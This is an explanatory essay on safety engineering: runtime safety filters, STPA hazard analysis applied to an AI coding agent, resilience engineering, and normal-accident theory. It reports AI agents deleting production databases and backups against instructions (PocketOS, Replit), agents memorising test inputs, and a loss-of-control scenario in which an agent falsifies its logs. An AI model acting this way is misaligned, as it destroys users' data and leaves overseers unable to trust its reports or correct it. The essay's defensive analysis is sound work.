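The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test he tried to climb above 6,900 metres and then descend below 5,700, but the aircraft stayed between the two. In others he flew at a "geofence", a virtual boundary around restricted airspace, and rolled hard towards it while the filter held the jet parallel to it. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, over five flights.

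However, the force on the pilot exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the filter restricted the command rather than the force itself, and the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the model. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored the wind. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed up and down as control passed between pilot and filter. A stronger filter would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted to leave the pilot some control. The filter also began to act quite far above the floor, which would annoy a pilot who wanted to fly low. Singletary and his colleagues discuss all of these problems. He runs a company that develops such filters commercially.

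### Learned controllers and language models

A human flew the aircraft in every one of these tests, although it can also fly under the control of an AI and the filter is meant to supervise both kinds of pilot. Auto GCAS also supervises people, and it has no machine learning. Both systems therefore support using filters on learned controllers only indirectly, through the argument that a filter works regardless of who or what gives the commands. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) nevertheless calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly. Singletary and colleagues cite an earlier success with a neural network that steers an aircraft along the ground.

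A pilot who deliberately tries to break the limits tests a filter severely, but a learned controller might test it more severely. The pilot had a few dozen attempts at most, while a learned controller may have practised millions of times in simulation. If breaking a limit raised its score, it could find the places where the filter's simplified model is wrong. The agents in SpecBench that memorised test inputs exploited a similar gap between what the tests measured and what they were meant to measure.

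For language models, researchers treat the text as a path through a space of possible states, and each new word is a step along it. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a filter that removes undesirable words from the model's choices as it writes, so that the text never crosses a toxicity threshold. A separate classifier scores the toxicity, and that score serves as the distance to the boundary.

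Such a filter can let the text run up to the threshold, where a small error would carry it across. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that keeps the text at least a set distance from the threshold. It proves that, under technical conditions on the model and the classifier, text that starts with enough clearance keeps it, and that if the clearance does fall below the set level, it recovers exponentially. In simulations on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, the filter kept greater clearance than earlier filters did. These simulations don't show how it would perform on the large models that people use.

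Unlike a car's brakes, a text filter can nearly always find a safe action, because it can choose another word or stop writing. Its weak point is the boundary. The proof covers only the classifier's score, so if the classifier rates a cruel but polite sentence as clearly harmless, the filter will let it through. A car's sensors can also misjudge the distance to a wall, but that distance is a physical quantity, and harm in text has no comparable quantity to measure.

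### What the guarantees assume

The mathematics guarantees safety only under certain conditions.

The controller must be able to measure the system's state, just as a plant's automatic shutdown must. Auto GCAS, which steers aircraft away from the ground, checks its own inputs because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The model must be close enough to reality. On a wet road the brakes might slow the car at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5, and the distance needed to stop from 20 m/s would rise from 60 metres to 100. A filter designed for a dry road would let the driver get within 70 metres of the wall at that speed, and the car would hit it at about 12 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the system deviates significantly from it. One remedy is to restrict the conditions of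 use, as the makers of driverless cars do.

Disturbances must have a known limit. Suppose hills can reduce braking by up to 1 m/s². Then 70 metres at 20 m/s is enough on every hill, and a designer can build that into the rule by adding 10 metres. If nobody knows how steep the steepest hill is, no distance is certain to be enough. Even with a known limit, a filter designed without allowing for disturbances may keep the system only within a somewhat enlarged version of its set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) analyses this case. The designer can compensate by drawing the written boundary some way inside the true one.

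The controller must be able to act strongly and early enough to keep the system inside the boundary. Someone must also be able to write the boundary as a function such as *h*, which is easy for a wall but hard for toxicity.

Every command must also pass through the filter, a condition that engineers rarely have to mention. Auto GCAS sits between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, so while the system is on, the pilot has no way around it to fly the aircraft into the ground.

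Organisations fail most of these conditions. No instrument measures how close a refinery is to disaster, and people may distort the readings that exist, as hospital staff did when they reported empty beds as still being cleaned. No model predicts how much a 25 per cent budget cut will reduce the safety margin. People also respond to the control itself, as Gibson and Crooks expected drivers to respond to better brakes, whereas a wall does not react to a car's safety filter. Nobody can put a firm upper limit on how severe a recession or an epidemic could be. If Cook and Rasmussen are right that only accidents reveal exactly where the boundary lies, nobody can write down *h* either.

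Power and delay are often the worst problems. At Texas City, a supervisor could stop the checks on the alarms, so the checks had less power than the person they were meant to restrain. Delay adds *vτ*, the drift that occurs before a correction takes effect, to the margin a system needs. If regulators need eight years to write a rule, an industry drifting steadily towards a boundary needs a margin of at least eight years' drift when they begin, plus the drift that occurs while companies put the rule into effect. An organisation also has no single control input. Managers can change a plant through its budget, its rota, a contractor's terms or a remark in a corridor, and no monitor checks all of these before they affect the equipment.

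The failures are a matter of degree. Some parts of an organisation, such as hospital beds, are easy to count and limit, and for these the idea of a recoverable state is useful even without a proof. Before an operation, staff can check whether an intensive-care bed is empty now. In the hospital that Cook and Rasmussen described, staff instead assumed that one would be free by the end of the operation.

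## How does a whole organisation enforce safety constraints?

No single filter can check every decision in an organisation, so people and equipment at every level have to share in enforcing its safety constraints. Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as breakdowns in this shared control, which can happen even when every part of the system works.

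The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the rental cars on board, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks. The device and the ferries both worked as designed, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem, so safety is in this sense a property of the whole system.

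A reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded in a similar way in 2014. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. Liquid then rose too high in a separation vessel, and an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep the liquid out. The safety equipment worked as its designers intended, but closing the outlet also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to control.

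Designers and operators had all believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody had repeated the tests as the catalyst's composition changed over the years. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell plants, without an explosion. Dutch inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents, and made a few spot checks on whether staff used them.

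### What each controller needs

A controller in STAMP can be a person, a team, a program or an institution. To enforce a constraint, it needs a goal, a model of what it controls, feedback, and a means of acting. The operators at Moerdijk lacked two of these:

| What a controller needs | The operators' situation |
|---|---|
| A goal | Start the reactor without a dangerous rise in pressure |
| A model of the process | Wrong: they thought a runaway reaction was impossible |
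| Feedback | Incomplete: sensors missed hot spots, and displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising |
| A means of acting | They could reduce the heat or shut the reactor down by hand |

The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they turned the heat up. They considered alarms and pressure swings normal during a startup. Replacement operators with the same beliefs and displays might well have done the same, though an investigator could call this human error.

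Better feedback can change behaviour without any retraining. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals survived in the real aircraft. The real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this cue, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer. The best solution was to add the movement to the software rather than strengthen the pedals or discipline the pilots.

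Controllers also control one another, and Leveson arranges them in a control structure that resembles Rasmussen's hierarchy. The managers at Moerdijk were controllers too, and their model of what operators could do was wrong. They relied on operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, but did not give them the training or information to do so.

### Analysing an AI agent step by step

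System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to look for such weaknesses before an accident. Its four steps can be applied to an imaginary company that runs booking software for car-rental firms and lets an AI coding agent change its production software, the live version that customers use.

The example resembles a real case. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

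Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, then identify the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the booking company, the analysis might start with:

| Hazard | Possible losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H1: No recoverable copy of production data exists | Customers lose their records and cannot trade | A recoverable copy must exist at all times |
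| H2: The production service returns errors | Customers cannot take bookings | The service must answer requests correctly |
| H3: Outsiders can read customer data | Customers lose their privacy | Only authorised people may read the data |

Each constraint is a requirement that the corresponding hazard must not occur. A hazard does not always cause a loss immediately. If the service fails at four in the morning, staff may repair it before anybody tries to book a car. The same point appears in slides from a conference workshop run by the computing association USENIX (2025): "Hazard states give you time".

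"The agent disobeys an instruction" would be a poor choice of hazard, because it is only one possible cause of H1. A tired engineer or a faulty script could also delete the data. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping causes out of this first list so that analysts don't narrow their search too early. The list should usually have no more than seven to ten hazards.

The second step is to draw the control structure:

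| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Developer and deployer | Rules, inspections, penalties | Incident reports, audits |
| Developer of the agent | The agent's design and training | Training, updates, withdrawal | Test results, deployers' complaints |
| Deployer (the booking company) | User and agent | Permissions, approval rules, backups | Logs, alerts, staff reports |
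| User (an engineer at the company) | Agent | Tasks, approvals, a stop command | Proposed changes, the agent's reports |
| Agent | Production software and data | Edits, releases, deletions | Error messages, test results |

The table shows who can send commands but not whether anybody obeys them. PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, as Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. An analyst would record that instruction as a control action and then ask what happens if it has no effect.

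Drawing the structure can also reveal gaps. In this one, the user learns what the agent has done partly from the agent's own reports, which could be false. The table also leaves out the cloud provider, which stores the data and carries out deletions. Analysts can add it, because they are expected to revise earlier steps as they learn more.

In the third step, analysts take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four forms: a controller fails to provide a necessary action, provides a harmful one, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps an action going for too long or too short a time. Two of the booking company's control actions give:

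| Form | The agent deletes a storage volume | The deployer blocks the agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | It leaves customer data in a test area open to outsiders (H3) | The deployer does not block an agent that is deleting production data (H1) |
| Provided | It deletes the only copy of production data (H1) | The deployer blocks the agent halfway through a repair, leaving the service broken (H2) |
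| Wrong time or order | It deletes the old copy before anyone has checked the new one (H1) | The block comes after the backups have gone (H1) |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because deletion is a single command | The deployer lifts the block before anyone has found the fault (H1) |

The same command can be safe or unsafe depending on context. Deleting a test volume is routine, so a ban on all deletion would stop useful work and could itself cause H3.

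The controllers higher up need the same analysis. A user might approve twenty changes at once without noticing that one deletes data. A developer might release an update without warning deployers that it makes the agent more persistent. A regulator might inspect a company's written policy but never check what the agent's credentials allow it to do.

The fourth step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe action might not work. For the deletion of the only copy, these might include:

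- The agent's model is wrong. It treats a production volume as a test volume because both have similar names.
- Feedback is missing. The cloud provider's interface does not warn that deleting a volume also deletes its backups.
- The deployer's model is wrong. Managers think the agent can reach only test data, but it has found a credential that works everywhere.
- A safe action comes too late. The user sends a stop command 30 seconds after a deletion that took nine.

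Versions of several of these appear in the PocketOS accounts. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent encountered a credential mismatch in a staging environment, where engineers try out changes, and then used a credential with very broad permissions. The cloud provider let one command delete the backups too, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Like the chemical reactor's alarm and trip, which read the same faulty sensor, the database and its backups shared a weakness, although they looked like two layers of protection.

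The scenarios lead to more specific constraints, each with somebody responsible for it:

1. No credential within the agent's reach may allow it to delete production data. The deployer enforces this, and the cloud provider must offer credentials narrow enough to make it possible.
2. Deleted data must remain recoverable for at least seven days, from a backup that the agent's commands cannot reach. The deployer sets up the backup and regularly tests that staff can restore it.
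3. A developer that learns its agent has destroyed production data must warn its other deployers and the regulator within three days. The regulator passes the warning to other developers.

The time limits are illustrative, but the first should depend on how long staff take to notice missing data. Either of the first two constraints could have saved PocketOS's data, regardless of why the agent sent the command. Like a relief valve, they work even when nobody foresaw the cause.

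The third constraint deals with a problem that no single company can solve. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that an agent from another company, Replit, deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. There had similarly been warning signs of the Moerdijk reaction at Shell's other plants. A regulator or industry body can collect incidents that individual companies would otherwise treat as unrelated.

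This example shows how the method works, but it draws on a known accident, so it is not evidence that analysts would have predicted that accident.

### What researchers found when they applied the method to AI

AI companies have mostly not published such an analysis. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no structured method for finding hazards. He suggested using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model tests, to check for hazards they had missed.

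Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology had already adapted seven of Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a crime-prediction model might pass a fairness test while police make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. If developers retrain the model on those arrests, its predictions can become discriminatory even though the software has not malfunctioned.

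Another lesson is to look for missing constraints instead of a single root cause. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla's first statement emphasised that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. Federal investigators found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and that its automation was neither designed nor able to recognise a crossing truck. Dobbe concludes that Tesla needed to prevent prolonged inattention, and either improve the vision system or restrict its use to places where its errors would not be dangerous.

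Dobbe also uses the four requirements for a controller to explain the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A risk-scoring system influenced decisions about families, so it had a means of acting. But it used illegitimate data, did not account for how a false accusation would affect a family, and had no safeguards. Enforcing a constraint against condemning families without justification would have required a proper way to challenge the result, which a more accurate model could not provide.

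In 2025, Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* applied this approach to the International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts. The report concluded that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, and that technical methods could not reliably prevent even "overtly unsafe outputs". He argues that neither finding is surprising, since technical tests usually leave out the context of use. The experts did recommend system safety methods, but not in their executive summary.

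Dobbe's reply also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Analysts cannot list the losses from every possible use of a general-purpose model, but they can analyse one use, such as the booking company's agent. His argument is therefore stronger against declaring a model safe for every use than against deploying it under specific constraints.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested how much of STPA applies to AI. They analysed a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that chooses insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each case, covering stages of development and use.

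The researchers kept the four steps but had to adapt them, and they published the result as a guideline called PHASE. The losses had to include harms that people may disagree about, such as reduced privacy or creativity. A component's place in the hierarchy could also change. For example, the sepsis model's warnings are advice to doctors, but if a hospital requires doctors to act on them, the model in effect controls the doctors. The researchers also added a type of causal scenario in which retraining, updates or new uses cause a system's abilities to outgrow its safeguards.

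Several of the problems they identified arose between teams. The people building image generators often used datasets that others had collected earlier, and had no way to report problems to those who had collected them. An analyst responsible for safety requirements might not have time to review a dataset before launch. For the sepsis model, the results of an accuracy test could look acceptable even if a doctor misunderstood a warning and made the wrong diagnosis.

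Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards they identified with experts and against published research. They did not compare PHASE with another method or measure whether it prevented any harm, and none of their cases involved an AI agent. The study shows that the method can describe AI systems in useful detail, but not that it makes them safer.

### Loss of control as a series of failures

Researchers disagree about which AI risks this approach should address. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that benchmark scores and alignment are properties of components and cannot establish safety on their own. They also reject studying hypothetical disasters "from AI" because they think such study distracts from how risks arise in real systems.

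Sourbut, who wrote the essay on Leveson's work mentioned in the first section, uses the same theory to study one such disaster, the loss of human control over AI. He modelled this risk at the UK AI Security Institute in 2024 and published his account in 2026 while working at the Future of Life Foundation.

His simplified control structure has an agent and its user at the bottom. Research and development shapes the agent before release, and a deployment and monitoring system controls it afterwards. Company leaders oversee both, while regulators, courts, insurers and the public oversee the companies. Analysts can examine any part in more detail and ask whether its controller still has what it needs.

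Sourbut describes loss of control as a process in which a failure at one level weakens the others, rather than as a single moment. Suppose the booking company's agent falsifies its logs. The deployer then loses its feedback and has no incident to report to the developer. The developer releases the next version with the same fault, and the regulator sees a record without accidents. If a copy of the agent is running elsewhere, the deployer cannot observe it or switch it off.

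People can also weaken the structure. A regulator may have too few staff to understand what companies send it, or may give way to lobbying. If AI takes over more research, fewer employees will be able to notice a problem, object to it or alert outsiders. Sourbut also thinks AI could strengthen control, for example by helping to trace which system carried out an action.

Analysts can use this account to find places to intervene before control is lost, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely the sequence is. The section comparing plants with AI discusses the problems that arise if an AI system might deliberately attack its controllers.

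### Comparisons with HAZOP and other methods

In 2018 STPA's inventors, Leveson and Thomas, wrote that in every comparison so far, it had found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But in 2026 Leveson wrote that there had been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the method of searching for deviations such as "more pressure". Published studies often used very simple systems, or compared HAZOP experts with people new to STPA.

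She thinks the best comparison is a 2022 study of equipment that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed that a supply of seal gas had to be shut off when the methanator, another part of the plant, tripped. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team, which did not know about the fire, later analysed the same system using only information from before it began operating. It identified the causes and the necessary corrections with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

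The result is impressive, but the comparison favoured STPA. It tested both methods against an incident that HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA. A fairer study would apply both methods to many new plants and record which hazards each missed. The HAZOP team also found useful problems of its own, and both methods identified ordinary faults such as blocked valves.

Lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, summarise two more studies in which STPA found problems that earlier analyses had missed. The US missile defence system had already been analysed with standard methods, but in three months two people using STPA found so many flaws that the government delayed deployment for six months to fix them. In a Japanese spacecraft study, STPA found everything in an earlier fault-tree analysis (a diagram of failures that could combine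 to cause an accident), plus further problems with design and software.

Google has adopted Leveson's approach for its online services. Mylius reports that two of its engineers spent five months on a part-time pilot, and that Google judged that finding the same defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google has since reported growing success in finding problems before they cause outages. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, engineers discuss adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

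Most of this evidence comes from people who developed or chose the method. It consists mainly of counts of problems found, which are easier to measure than accidents prevented. A longer list of problems is useful only if it contains ones that matter and the organisation fixes them. The evidence is good enough to justify using STPA alongside HAZOP for systems with a lot of software, but not abandoning HAZOP.

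### Does the result depend on the analyst?

Two teams can draw different control structures for the same company. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect the result, and that a careless analyst can leave out the social factors the method is supposed to include. They recommend using several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists.

New analysts also tend to get stuck when building causal scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for the scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This should help with careless omissions, but it would help less when everyone wrongly assumes the same thing, as people at Moerdijk did when they believed the catalyst was harmless.

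AI could reduce the labour involved, but it adds another source of error. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. The analysis found that the tool could email a report before errors were resolved, or fail to log a call to the model. Someone could also tamper with the description of a system to steer the tool's conclusions.

### Can managers set priorities without probabilities?

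The layers-of-protection calculation for the chemical reactor gave an accident rate, which managers could use to compare repairs. STPA does not produce a rate. It assumes the worst plausible conditions, and Leveson defines risk by how effectively the controls enforce the constraints. A company that identifies 50 unsafe control actions but can afford to correct only ten this year therefore has to choose which ten without accident rates to compare them.

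Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do, so a calculated probability can be misleading. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had predicted that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. STPA records which losses each unsafe action could cause, so analysts can rank the actions by those losses instead.

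The battery case is a good reason to distrust some probabilities, but ranking by severity alone can also mislead. It would rank a remote chance of losing all the data above a weekly fault that loses some of it. Organisations can use STPA to find the scenarios and add probabilities where they have reliable failure records, as they often do for valves and sensors. For a new AI agent, they may have to rely on severity and on how many independent controls guard against each scenario.

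### Can analysts find the hazards at design time?

An analysis describes how people expect a system to work, but AI models, users and organisations all change. Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that STPA therefore relies too heavily on finding hazards during design. The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the number of settings. Twenty on-off settings have about a million combinations, and 40 have about a trillion.

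One of his examples is a friendly-fire incident near Kandahar in 2001. Someone changed the battery in a GPS unit, which reset the unit to give its own position instead of the target's. The equipment was working, but in a different mode from the one its users needed.

STPA does not require analysts to list every state. If the booking company has 12 control actions, analysts consider each in four forms, which gives 48 combinations however many settings the software has. Finding the contexts that make each action unsafe is still difficult, because analysts may overlook one. A deletion command, for example, is dangerous only in certain circumstances, and future software may create new ones.

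Leveson proposes recording the assumptions behind the analysis and monitoring them as leading indicators, signs that risk is rising before an accident. At Moerdijk, a check for changes in the catalyst could have prompted new tests. The booking company assumes that its agent cannot delete the backups. It could test this each week by trying to delete a dummy backup with the agent's credentials, and suspend the agent if the attempt succeeded. Rismani and colleagues similarly recommend revising the analysis as a model or its use changes.

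Harel would go further and have the system check itself as it runs. Engineers would define a limited set of operating scenarios in advance, and every component would have to agree on which one applied. If the system could not match its situation to any of them, it would switch to a safe mode that allowed only cautious actions. He acknowledges that this would make the analysis considerably more complex. Engineers may also miss a scenario, although the safe mode gives some protection when they do.

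Monitoring works best for assumptions that somebody has written down. Shell had once tested the catalyst with ethylbenzene, so it could have known that safety depended on the result. An unrecognised assumption will not appear on any list of indicators, and the first sign that it is wrong may be an accident.

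## What happens when events fall outside the planned envelope?

Designers set a safe operating envelope with certain events in mind, but other events will happen too. At Moerdijk, the relief devices could not control a reaction that everyone had thought impossible. Designers can widen an envelope, but it can't cover everything because money is limited and conditions keep changing. When events fall outside the envelope, safety depends on resilience, the capacity to keep functioning or to fail gradually.

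David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, helped found the field of resilience engineering. His paper *Resilience is a Verb* (2018) describes resilience as a set of things a system can do, rather than a state it reaches. One of these is noticing signs of trouble early enough to start adapting.

### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

Every system can handle only a limited range of events. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a system brittle if its performance collapses quickly when events fall outside that range. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond the usual range by bringing in new resources, methods or priorities.

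Suppose a hospital emergency department can treat 10 patients an hour and normally receives eight. After a train crash, 16 arrive every hour for four hours. If the department can call in off-duty staff, it can treat 15 an hour until the queue has gone:

| Extra staff arrive | Patients waiting after four hours | Further time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24 | 12 hours |
| After three hours | 19 | 2.7 hours |
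| After one hour | 9 | 1.3 hours |

The extra staff and the speed of the call for help both make a large difference, but on an ordinary day the three departments would perform identically. A manager who abolished the on-call list would save money at once and see no harm, just as nobody would notice a disconnected trip at a chemical plant. Woods warns that organisations under production pressure easily cut the resources that let people adapt, because they do not see why those resources are needed.

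He proposes that managers watch for saturation, when current demands use up all of a system's capacity to respond. The important measure is how much capacity remains relative to upcoming demand. The department in the example has room for two more patients an hour on a normal day. If it routinely received 9.5 patients an hour, it would look more efficient, but a much smaller accident would overwhelm it.

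Adapting can also mean changing the method. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, existing guidelines called for aggressive treatment of low blood oxygen. In the *Increment* interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods cites the uncertainty over whether to put patients with the new disease on ventilators quickly or wait. Health workers had to learn while treating patients.

Woods describes three ways this ability breaks down. An organisation may run out of responses because problems spread faster than it can mobilise. Its groups may work at cross-purposes, like the hospital units that hid empty beds when their hospital "went solid". Or it may keep using an approach that no longer works. His example is the space shuttle *Columbia*, lost in 2003 after people under production pressure discounted evidence that it was operating well outside its boundaries.

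Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* explains that Woods and Rasmussen mean different things by "boundary". In Rasmussen's model, pressure to save money and effort moves the operating point towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Woods's boundary is the limit of what a system can handle, and the same pressure makes the system more brittle when events reach that limit. A train crash pushed the emergency department past Woods's boundary, whether or not its staff had relaxed any practices.

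Rasmussen and Woods also propose different remedies. Rasmussen wanted to show people the boundary so that they could stay inside it. Woods expects events to push every system to its boundary eventually, and wants people to be able to extend it when that happens. His approach suits a hospital, where extra staff can treat more patients, better than a chemical plant, where extra staff cannot raise the pressure at which a steel vessel bursts. Resilience at the plant has to come from measures such as stopping the feed, isolating the vessel and getting people away.

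### Perrow's case that some accidents are normal

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that people could always adapt in time. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he recalls being asked in 1979 for a paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The theory he developed from it, published as *Normal Accidents* in 1984, depends on two properties of a system.

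Interactions are complex when parts can affect one another in ways that nobody expects. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, for instance, so a fault can travel between stages that seem unrelated. Coupling is tight when steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry, places whole industries on a chart of the two:

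| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities |

Perrow thought that nuclear plants combined the unexpected interactions of a university with a dam's potential for disastrous failure. A university can replace an absent teacher or delay a bad decision, and engineers can usually understand why a dam failed, but he thought nuclear plants lacked both advantages.

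The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by cutting back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the reactor core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

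Designers would struggle to foresee such a combination. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of failures and 41 billion sets of four. Most are harmless, but nobody can examine them all. Adding safeguards also adds parts, which creates more combinations. Perrow called accidents of this kind system accidents. He concluded that they are "normal", meaning an inescapable property of the system, even if very rare. He wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

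He also doubted that an organisation could give them both the central and the local control they need. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion, while complex interactions require local control because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small failures.

### Organisations that seemed to avoid accidents

In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying hazardous organisations that had few accidents, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. The researchers came to call these organisations high-reliability organisations. They gathered their evidence by spending time with air traffic controllers, the managers of an electricity grid and the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers.

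*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) found that the aircraft carriers it studied performed very well, even though aircraft took off and landed on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons, and nearly the whole crew changed every 40 months or so. The paper traced this performance partly to the turnover. Almost everyone aboard was learning one job while teaching another, so people kept questioning how they did things and were less likely to become complacent.

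The crews had also found a way around Perrow's dilemma. A carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, but during flight operations people worked more like equals. Even the most junior person on deck had a duty to stop flights if they saw a danger, without asking a superior. Nobody punished a mistaken stop, and officers often praised a correct one in public.

According to Rochlin and colleagues, the Navy's manuals recorded past errors and provided "boundaries to prevent certain actions known to have adverse outcomes". The manuals gave little guidance on how to run the whole operation well, which crews learned at sea. The Navy thus set fixed limits and left crews free to act within them, much as Rasmussen recommended ten years later.

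### Which side did the evidence support?

Neither side had a fair test. The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, so it could not tell whether those with bad records behaved the same way. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the group also studied only parts of larger organisations, which may not represent the whole. Flight operations, for example, are one of many tasks on a carrier.

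Perrow had the opposite problem, since he started from accidents. He conceded that most of the famous disasters after 1984, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger*, resulted from large, avoidable mistakes and were not system accidents. He also admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity or coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

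Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, compared Perrow's chart with accident records and found a poor match. Commercial aircraft are in the chart's most dangerous quarter but have a very low accident rate, while mining is low on the chart but has historically been very dangerous. They also faulted the Berkeley group for treating air traffic control as tightly coupled. Its designers had loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake.

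Some of the evidence can support either side. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons. Perrow reports that Sagan tested both theories against these cases and found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses could show either how lucky the country had been or how well its defences had worked.

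A long record without accidents doesn't prove that a system is safe. Leveson and colleagues note that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of 60 years without a detonation would have been 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 55 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the system is truly safe or would probably fail within a century.

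The two sides are closer on what to do. Perrow wrote that separation rules had loosened the coupling of air traffic control, and that many industries had become more linear over time. Leveson's group adds that the same industry can choose very different designs. Engineers can therefore reduce coupling by adding time, space or stock between steps, though this usually makes the system somewhat less efficient. Perrow's argument is strongest for systems where they have not done so.

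### Safety-II and Leveson's criticism

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who founded resilience engineering with Woods and others, took the interest in successful organisations further. He used the name Safety-I for the traditional aim of having as few things as possible go wrong, and Safety-II for the aim of having as many things as possible go right. If one operation in 10,000 ends in an accident, people who study only accidents ignore the other 9,999. Hollnagel argued that success and failure both come from the adjustments people constantly make to suit the conditions of their work, and that these adjustments usually succeed.

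Leveson rejected this in a 2020 paper proposing what she called Safety-III. She considered Safety-I a caricature, because safety engineers had spent decades removing hazards from designs before anyone was hurt, rather than just waiting for accidents and counting them. She also objected to relying on workers to adapt. She thought designers should make the whole system able to control its hazards, which is the aim of STAMP.

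Hollnagel had already answered part of this by presenting Safety-II as a complement to Safety-I and expecting many existing methods to remain in use. Resilience engineers also say that observing how people adapt does not mean approving of it. If an organisation punishes every departure from procedure, people will hide their departures and managers will not be able to learn from them.

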